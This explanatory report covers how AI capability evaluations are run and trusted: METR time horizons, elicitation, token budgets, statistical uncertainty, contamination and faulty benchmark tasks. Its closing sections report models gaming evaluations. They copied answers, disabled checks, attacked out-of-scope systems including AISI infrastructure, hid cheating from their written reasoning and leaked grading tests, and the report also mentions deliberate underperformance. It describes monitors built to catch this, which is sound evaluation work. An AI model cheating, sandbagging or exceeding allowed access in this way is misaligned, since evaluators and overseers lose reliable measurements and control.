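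The method also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 models, using a curve whose slope could vary with task length. Among tasks that take humans two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A rise in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than the usual one did.

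### How Time Horizon 1.1 ran out of long tasks

METR's next version, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

The new tasks also changed the estimates themselves. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Neither model had changed, so old and new scores aren't comparable, as with SWE-bench.

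Models soon outgrew the longer suite as well. A curve can't show where a model's success drops off unless the model fails enough tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved some of METR's hardest tasks. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, but *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the interval ran from five hours to 66. The estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, yet the data couldn't show whether the gain was real.

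In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a 50% horizon of around 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the resulting alarm by arguing that the suite still had plenty of room at 80% success. That is a good reason to keep reporting the 80% horizon when the 50% horizon is too long to measure reliably. This will only help for a while, though, because the 80% horizon will eventually reach the longest tasks too.

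Another weakness at the top of the scale was that METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks. Measuring the rest would have been expensive. METR typically uses about four human attempts per task, and four attempts at a 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled work, with no guarantee that anyone would succeed.

### The longer and more open-ended tasks of November 2026

METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) assessed public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new suite, TH2, includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can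 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, so a horizon of a week is less certain than one of an hour, which METR could check by timing people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same is true of the new suite, a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

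METR also gave models tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but the METR researchers who scored them didn't consider any useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these matter because AI researchers have to make decisions that no script can check, such as which research direction to pursue. The tasks are also harder to train for, because success is vaguely defined or takes a long time to show. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short, but thought much more work was needed.

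These results are a good reason not to assume that a model with a one-week horizon can do any week of a researcher's work. Because the evaluation-design result is zero, it shows that models fall short but not by how much. It would also be easier to interpret if we knew what share of human-designed evaluations the same staff find useful. If that share is low, some of the models' failure reflects a demanding standard.

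### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the original tasks are so unrealistic that the results are almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. A script marks every task. The agents never have to deal with other agents, they rarely have to limit their use of resources, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin takes this list of limitations from METR, which had acknowledged them.

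METR replies that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length but improve at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. Kwa and colleagues found this by rating their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as whether the situation was new or changed during the work. The finding supports METR's estimate of how fast models are improving more than its estimate of how capable they are. However, even the messiest of these tasks were marked automatically, and METR says that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

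Figures from real work suggest that the difference in level is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting a METR-style curve to those two points gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, far shorter than the 50% horizon of a working week on METR's suite. The comparison is rough, partly because the two figures may not cover the same models.

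Some of the gap may arise because the two organisations are counting different people's time. Kwa and colleagues tested people and agents on issues in METR's own software. Contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, the same adjustment would turn two hours into roughly 11 to 40 hours, which could close most of the gap. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

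This adjustment can't answer Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. A constant difference between contractors and staff would not produce a widening gap. Four months of data from one company is thin evidence, but it counts against METR's claim that performance on messy and tidy work improves at a similar rate.

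### The people who set the scale

Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR responds that it wanted skilled professionals, and that its times are probably too long for experts because the people it hired lacked the background knowledge they would have in their own jobs. This answers the charge of bias only if readers remember which people the hours refer to, and it doesn't address the sample's size. Nguyen and Fithian also note that 29% of tasks in the 228-task suite use an expert's value instead of contractors' times.

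Leaving out failed attempts causes an error in the other direction, because a task looks quicker than it is if the slower people give up. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would also look too short and the chart would understate recent progress. This possible bias remains untested because METR has not published the data needed to check it.

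Even with a better sample, human time would be an imperfect measure of difficulty for a model. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that models struggle with some spatial problems that people find easy, and quickly finish some work that would take a person a very long time. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematics problems and concluded that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and tasks. A horizon should therefore be reported with a description of both.

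### Training on similar tasks

Developers have a strong incentive to do well on METR's chart. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time-horizon scores. Developers can prepare for METR's private tasks without access to them by training on other programming tasks that can be marked automatically.

METR's precautions mainly guard against tasks leaking into training data. The issues from its own software were also a useful check, because models could not have seen them in training but did about as well as expected from the time contractors took. But that test was small, included only models from early 2025 or before, and can't rule out an advantage from practice on similar work.

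If training on thousands of programming tasks makes a model better at programming, its longer horizon is real. But the score is misleading as evidence about work that developers can't train models for as easily. METR's judgement tasks partly test this. The poor results are what one would expect if much of the progress came from training on checkable tasks, but also if judgement were simply harder for models.

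An institute can check whether developers are training for well-known benchmarks by writing private tasks in a different style and testing each new model on both. If scores on the well-known benchmarks rise much faster, the institute should suspect such training.

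## Running the test and reporting its uncertainty

Even well-designed private tasks give a misleading score if the tester runs them badly. A model may fail because the instructions are unclear, it lacks the right tools, it refuses the task, or it runs out of tokens halfway through. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK and the US, adds that the company hosting a model may, without testers noticing, serve it in a degraded form, for instance with a shorter limit on the text it can take in.

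### Getting a model's best performance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. According to AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that good elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Testers can prompt the model to break a task into steps, give it tools such as a command line or internet access, and use scaffolds that let it revise its work. They can also generate several answers and choose the best, or have copies of the model criticise each other.

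AISI and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommend broadly the same procedure:

1. Set a baseline. Run the model with a simple set-up on a few tasks, and compare the results with published scores. A large gap may mean that something is wrong with the hosting or the code.
2. Read the transcripts of failed runs to find out why they failed. A model that misread the instructions needs a different remedy from one that had no way to run its code.
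3. Change the prompt, tools, scaffold or settings, and measure the effect. Record the changes that didn't help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.
4. Fix the set-up and run it on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps. Report only this result.

The last step guards against luck. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and the model's true success rate is 40% with every prompt. If the results vary independently, the best prompt will typically score about 53%. Without this step, the team would report a 13-point improvement that doesn't exist.

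To prevent this, the Network suggests dividing the tasks into three sets. Testers explore freely with two to five tasks, tune the set-up on about 70–80% of the rest, and keep the other 20–30% for the final run. These shares are a rule of thumb and work badly for small benchmarks. A benchmark of 100 tasks would have only 20 to 30 left for the final run, too few for a precise score. An institute with 100 good private tasks would do better to tune on similar public tasks and save most of the private ones for the final run.

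Testers comparing models should always mark the answers in the same way, but they need not use the same prompt. A prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's score is then a poor measure of what it could do. If the aim is to find each model's best performance, equal effort on elicitation is fairer than identical wording. But no amount of prompting guarantees a model's best performance, because a model might underperform deliberately.

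### What larger token budgets reveal

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while working on a task. The token budget, which limits the number of tokens in each attempt, can greatly change the result.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added earlier results from two cyber benchmarks, for a total of seven benchmarks and 12 models, though no benchmark covered more than ten of the models. They combined three simple methods:

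- larger budgets, of 5 million to 30 million tokens per run on the five main benchmarks and up to 100 million on the cyber ones;
- compaction, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with the model's own summary, so that the run can continue beyond the amount of text the model can take in at once;
- repeated submission, which lets the model hand in one answer after another. In half of the runs on the main benchmarks, the model learned whether each answer was correct.

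The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level that published tests typically use.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
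| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam differed widely between models.

AISI's blog post on this research, *More compute, more capability*, gives figures that look larger. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks and about 22% on maths and academic tasks, with a limit of 5 million tokens for Humanity's Last Exam. The post doesn't specify whether these gains are relative or in percentage points, but they are almost certainly relative. Models averaged 62.5% on FrontierMath at 10 million tokens after gaining 11.7 points, so they started at about 51% and their relative gain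 was about 23%. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose only 11.9 points over a much wider range of budgets, so they can't have risen by an average of 22 points between 1 million and 5 million tokens. If the software figure is also relative, a model that solved 52% of tasks at 1 million tokens would solve about 65% at 10 million.

The 25% figure is consistent with the small software gains in the table because the starting points differ. Published software tests often already allow far more than 1 million tokens, and most of the improvement comes at token budgets below their upper limits.

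On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and little when feedback is weak or absent. Repeated submission did help on HealthBench, adding about 14 points on a pass/fail version of the score. Part of this gain comes from generous marking, because McFadyen and colleagues credited each run with its best answer, even though models sometimes replaced a good answer with a worse one that a real user might have kept.

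The cyber results changed most. About 8% of AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which each test one skill such as breaking a code, were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Using a fitted trend, AISI also estimated that the best models' 80% time horizon on these tasks was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's own horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The budget also affects how fast models appear to be improving, so forecasters need to know it.

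### Why a fixed cap hides the longest tasks

Longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve it. When the time a human needs for a task doubled, the tokens needed rose by a factor of about 1.6 to 2, though with a lot of variation around the trend. AISI's post gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. These rise faster than the fitted trend, so they are rough guides at best.

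Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens and the number needed grows in proportion to human time. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, a model can't finish any task that takes a person longer than two and a half hours. It scores zero on those tasks however able it is, so a time horizon calculated from the results will be too short. This effect appears in The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

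Testers can check for this problem without guessing the right cap in advance. They record how many tokens each successful run used before it first succeeded, and plot the share of runs that had succeeded by each token count. If the curve is still rising at the cap, some unfinished runs would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

McFadyen and colleagues used the last doubling of the token budget to judge whether a curve was still rising. They converted the gain into percentage points per tenfold increase in budget and treated anything below one point as nearly flat. For example, if a score rises from 60% at 5 million tokens to 61.5% at 10 million, the gain is 1.5 points for one doubling, or about 5 points per tenfold increase, so the curve is still rising even though the last step looks small. All six models tested on TerminalBench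 and all ten tested on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at the budget cap.

A flat curve shows that giving the same set-up more tokens is unlikely to help, which a single score can't show. It doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because a better scaffold might still raise the score. Readers often can't tell whether a reported score comes from the flat part of the curve. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

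### What an attacker could afford

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the testing company Irregular, reports that cyber runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At $10 a run, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model. That may strain a small evaluator's budget, but an institute can afford it, and a criminal could easily pay $60 for a run. A cap of 2.5 million tokens may be a sensible way to save money, but attackers can realistically spend more than that.

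Much larger token budgets become expensive. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5.4 points per doubling, so reaching 40% would take around 180 million tokens.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If short runs cost $1 each and succeed 5% of the time, a success costs $20 on average. If long runs cost $10 each and succeed 30% of the time, a success costs about $33. An attacker would then do better with many short runs, but only if short runs sometimes succeed at the task, which they never will if it needs 30 million tokens. An average over a whole benchmark can hide this difference between tasks, so the cost per success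 should be calculated for groups of similar tasks.

Besides attackers' money, AISI considers how well they could elicit a model's abilities and whether they know enough to write good prompts and judge the output. A test simulating an amateur might use plain prompts and a standard scaffold, while one simulating a hostile state should use the best set-up the testers can build.

Attackers also differ in how quickly they learn whether an attempt worked. A hacker can see whether a break-in succeeded, but someone following laboratory instructions may not find out for weeks. Such feedback affects test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission raised scores by 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and by 9.3 points when they weren't. Testers should give this feedback only if the attacker they have in mind would get it.

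An institute should therefore report at least a cheap run that almost anyone could copy and, if it can afford one, a run with a budget large enough for the curve to flatten. The gap between the two results is useful because more people will be able to afford the expensive result as token prices fall.

### The standard error of 100 tasks

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 40. Another 100 tasks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

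standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. With p = 0.4 and n = 100, the standard error is 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from roughly 30% to 50%. Halving the interval's width would take 400 tasks.

The formula fails for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model solves none of the 100 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero. Wilson's interval, which suits such scores, runs from 0% to 3.7% in this case.

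Now suppose a second model solves 50 of the same tasks. If the tester treats the two scores as independent, the 10-point difference has an interval from −4 to 24, so it could easily be luck. But both models attempted the same tasks, so the tester can compare them task by task. If the second model solved 15 tasks that the first failed, and the first solved five that the second failed, the interval runs from 1.5 to 18.5 points. This comparison favours the second model and requires no extra runs.

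### Repeated runs and related tasks

Models' answers vary between runs even at settings meant to remove randomness, but repeating each task adds less information than the number of results suggests. Five runs of 100 tasks produce 500 results, but these are not independent, because a model that solves a task once is likely to solve it again. Putting n = 500 into the formula therefore gives a standard error, 2.2 points, that is too small.

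The correction depends on ρ (rho), the correlation between two runs of the same task. It is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With k runs per task, the standard error should be multiplied by:

√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.6, running each of the 100 tasks five times gives a standard error of 4.0 points, which is 1.84 times what 500 independent runs would give. The extra 400 runs therefore reduce the standard error only from 4.9 points to 4.0. A tester with money for 500 runs would learn more about the ability from 500 different tasks, if they existed. Repeated runs are much more useful if the tester only wants to know how the model does on these exact 100 tasks, because the standard error then falls to about 1.4 points.

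Related tasks cause the same problem. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 families of five variants, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. Even with one run per task, the benchmark is then only as informative as 33 unrelated tasks. The standard error rises from 4.9 points to 8.5, and the interval around 40% widens to about 23% to 57%.

These calculations don't account for marking errors. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models re-mark a sample of answers to Humanity's Last Exam. The original automatic grader had rejected 22 of 184 correct answers and accepted one of 2,186 wrong ones. With one answer per task, a grader like this would turn a true score of 40% into about 35%. Adding more tasks would narrow the uncertainty range without correcting this error.

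### One attempt or several

Pass@1 is the chance that a model succeeds on a single attempt, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The two can differ greatly for the same model.

Suppose two models both have a pass@1 of 40% on a benchmark of 100 tasks. The first has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. The second always solves the same 40 tasks and never solves the others, so its pass@10 is still 40%. An attacker who can try ten times and recognise a success should prefer the first model. Someone who needs the same task done every day might prefer the second, if that task is one of the 40.

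Testers can use the same set of attempts to estimate pass@k for different values of k. If a model succeeds in two of ten runs, five runs picked at random from the ten would include at least one success 78% of the time, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

Ten attempts normally use ten times the tokens, so a fair comparison holds the total fixed. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the budget:

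| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (pass/fail version) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Fresh starts helped most on the two benchmarks where models simply answer questions. They helped newer models less, and three of the newest did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with a single long run. A tester who wants the highest score therefore has to try both methods.

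*Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends replacing pass@k with average scores and intervals, because these ranked models more reliably from few samples in simulations and on maths benchmarks. This is good advice for ranking, but a government can't learn from average scores what a persistent attacker could achieve. The paper also advises declaring a difference between models only when their intervals don't overlap, which is stricter than necessary. In the example with 40 and 50 tasks solved, the models' separate intervals overlap, but comparing their results task by task shows a difference.

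### Borrowing strength with HiBayES

An institute often wants a score for each subject as well as an overall one, but may have only a few tasks per subject. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical method and free software for this problem. The method is a hierarchical model that represents how evaluation data are grouped, with runs inside tasks, tasks inside subjects and subjects inside broader areas. In a simple version, the log-odds of success are the sum of an overall level, a subject effect and a task effect.

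The method estimates all the subjects together and pulls each one towards the average. The pull is stronger when a subject has few results or when the subjects seem alike. Suppose a model solves all five tasks in one subject but averages 40% elsewhere. Those five tasks alone would give an estimate of 100%. If the method gives the other subjects as much weight as ten tasks, it in effect adds four successes in ten attempts, and the estimate becomes (5 + 4) / (5 + 10), or 60%. Real HiBayES estimates are more complicated but work on the same principle. Luettgau and colleagues say the method gives stable results with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional tests become unreliable.

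The result is a range of plausible values with a probability for each, which helps when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a policy that treats 25% correct as worrying, and note that 24.9% and 25.1% should hardly lead to different decisions. If a model solves 30 of 100 unrelated tasks, and the tester began with no view about its success rate, there is about an 88% chance that the true rate exceeds 25%. Officials can then decide whether 88% is enough to act on.

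If a model is exceptional at one dangerous subject and the benchmark has only five tasks on it, pulling scores towards an average will make that ability look more ordinary than it is. An institute should therefore publish the raw results beside the adjusted ones and write more tasks for any subject that stands out.

Bayesian methods also require starting assumptions, which matter most when data are scarce, and someone has to check that the calculation has worked. A simpler method may be enough for a large benchmark with one run per task. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) favours conventional statistics overall, though one of its recommendations is a Bayesian interval. It argues that reporting no uncertainty is a far greater risk than choosing the less suitable approach.

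### Deciding when to stop with optstop

HiBayES analyses results after the tester has collected them. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, another free tool from the Institute, which checks during the test whether more runs are worth paying for. It estimates the success rate as results arrive and stops when the range of plausible values is narrow enough, for example when a range five percentage points wide has a 97% chance of containing the true rate. It can stop testing one task while continuing with others, so the money goes to the tasks with the most uncertain results. The tasks should come in random order, because a series of easy ones at the start would skew its estimate.

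Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, since the test may end before the first one. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop makes the test run longer by multiplying the width of the range by five before comparing it with the target.

Pilditch tested the tool on nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. It would have saved between 57% and 97% of the runs, and the final scores differed from those of the full tests by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. These were question and writing benchmarks, and the tool may save a smaller share of runs on agent tasks. The lowest success rate was about 5%, so this experiment didn't test the safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch checked separately.

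A run can also end because the range has stopped narrowing, even if it is still wider than the target. This will be common on small benchmarks. At a success rate near 50%, a range five points wide needs about 1,900 independent results, which 100 tasks can't supply however often a model repeats them. A report should therefore give the final range and say why the run ended. If the range is too wide for the decision at hand, the institute needs more tasks.

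## Checking whether a score can be trusted

A score with a narrow confidence interval can still be wrong. The model may have seen the answers in training, some tasks may be faulty, the model may have cheated, or it may have acted differently because it recognised the test. Testers should check for these problems in roughly that order, since reading thousands of transcripts is of little use if the tasks are broken.

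### Leaked answers

Contamination usually happens by accident, because developers train models on internet text that can include benchmark questions, their answers and discussions of both. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because anyone can read the original repairs online.

There are several ways to look for it:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the questions | Exact copies | Reworded copies. Outsiders also rarely have access to the data |
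| Ask the model to recite a task or its solution | Proof that it has seen that task | Tasks it learned from but can't recite |
| Reword the questions | Memorised wording | Models that trained on a reworded copy |
| Write new questions of the same kind | Memorised originals and memorised rewordings | Small effects, because the new questions may be easier or harder |
| Compare models trained before and after the benchmark came out | Little in practice | Most cases, because few models are old enough to be clean |

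In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) tested how well rewording questions detects contamination, using versions of Llama 2, a small open model, that other researchers had contaminated on purpose. When the wording changed, versions trained on the leaked test lost 18.7 percentage points more than a clean version did. Versions trained only on legitimate practice questions showed no such effect. The check flagged six of the eight models in the main leaked group. It missed all eight that had trained on the reworded questions, though newly written questions exposed them.

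The comparison with a clean model is essential because rewording can make questions harder for every model. On one benchmark, even clean models lost about 21 points after rewording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that rewording cut six models' accuracy on law and ethics questions by an average of 20 points. Some of that drop may be due to contamination and some to harder wording.

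Xiao and Cheng tried to detect contamination by comparing models with earlier and later training cutoffs, but couldn't make it work. For nine of the 11 benchmarks, one collection of 12 models had no model whose training data ended before the benchmark's release. A larger collection had a few such models, but they were so old and weak that the comparison couldn't separate the effect of contamination from differences in ability.

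Contamination had little effect on rankings. The 47 public models ranked in almost the same order on reworded questions as on the originals, and none moved more than three places. This is reassuring for someone choosing between models, although all 47 were older open models. It is less useful to a government that plans to act when a score passes a fixed level, because contamination can raise every model's score together.

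A model can score much higher on old questions than on new ones. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company was concerned about contamination and built a second version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

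Contamination may not explain the whole difference, because the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit. With only 20 flaws, the interval around 39% runs from roughly 20% to 60%. Whatever the cause, the perfect score poorly predicted how Astra would do against a newly disclosed flaw. The lower score still isn't reassuring, because Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

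### Faulty tasks

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of SWE-bench's faulty tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9% and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%:

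- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One set of tests looked for a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description had not asked for. In one case the description covered one bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the tasks except these would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could legitimately get.

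GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting missing from the task description, and in its reasoning the model named the later software version that introduced the setting. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three reproduced details of a task or its original fix that they could only have learned in training. This proves that answers leaked, but it doesn't show how much the leak raised the models' scores.

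OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 27.4%, and a review by engineers put it at 34.1%.

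By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%. If only 66% to 73% of the tasks are sound, at least 8 to 14 points of that score came from broken tasks. Some of these had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. On others, the model presumably passed by guessing or recalling what the tests required.

Reviewers who look only at tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, will find tests that reject correct solutions but miss tests that accept wrong ones, so they should also check a sample of passes. In question sets, errors in the answer key can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. An expert can find these errors quickly by starting with questions where several strong models agree on an answer that the key rejects.

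### Cheating on sound tasks

Cheating means reaching a passing score by a shortcut that the task's rules forbid or its designers did not intend, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. In late 2025 CAISI searched its own test records and found two main kinds. Some agents looked up the answer, as when GPT-5 found a published walkthrough of a hacking challenge and copied the solution. This can happen even if the training data contained nothing about the task. Other agents satisfied the scoring script without doing the work. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made a check in the program fail, but switched off the check instead.

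Successful cheating was fairly rare in these records, though unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The search found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by cheating, which added about one percentage point to its score.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, measured attempts in tests where models have to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system. The rules say which systems a model may attack. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models, each with 475 runs:

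| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between the highest and lowest cheating rates is probably real. AISI had not prompted any of the models to cheat. The models searched the internet for solutions, probed the testing software and attacked systems that weren't the target, including AISI's own infrastructure in one case. More capable models did not clearly cheat more, and AISI thinks how developers train a model matters a great deal.

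To find the attempts, AISI had a language model read the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tried it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. The rates in the table are minimums because the monitor may still miss some attempts, and they include attempts that failed. AISI's staff read transcripts before publishing any ability score, and as far as they know, undetected cheating has not inflated any published score.

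Asking the models did not work. They didn't consistently admit to an attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a misunderstanding.

Reading the models' reasoning didn't reveal all the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 chooses when to write out its reasoning, and The Decoder reports that it wrote none for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. Some models' reasoning did address whether an action would break the rules, but they took the action anyway. A tester therefore needs a record of the model's actions as well as its written reasoning.

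### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a result almost meaningless, as METR found when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in 2026. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

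| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given, since this is far beyond what the tasks can measure |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

How a tester scores cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the tester drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's 50% horizon would appear longer than 16 hours under the last rule and shorter under the other two.

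METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is fair as a penalty, but it treats every cheating run as one in which the model couldn't have done the task. A model may take a shortcut even on a task it could have solved, so the estimate of 11.3 hours may be too low.

Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for reading an answer it should not have seen. It also removes many of the failures on long tasks that METR's curve depends on, so the estimate far exceeds the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

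Leaving out the runs where the model cheated would give an accurate score only if cheating had nothing to do with whether the model could solve the task. Models may well cheat most when they are stuck, in which case the remaining runs would overstate the model's ability. Dropping the runs also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

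METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of both.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. That was a reasonable judgement, but the scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer, and a tester who uses the trend to interpret a doubtful result can't also use that result to check whether the trend still holds.

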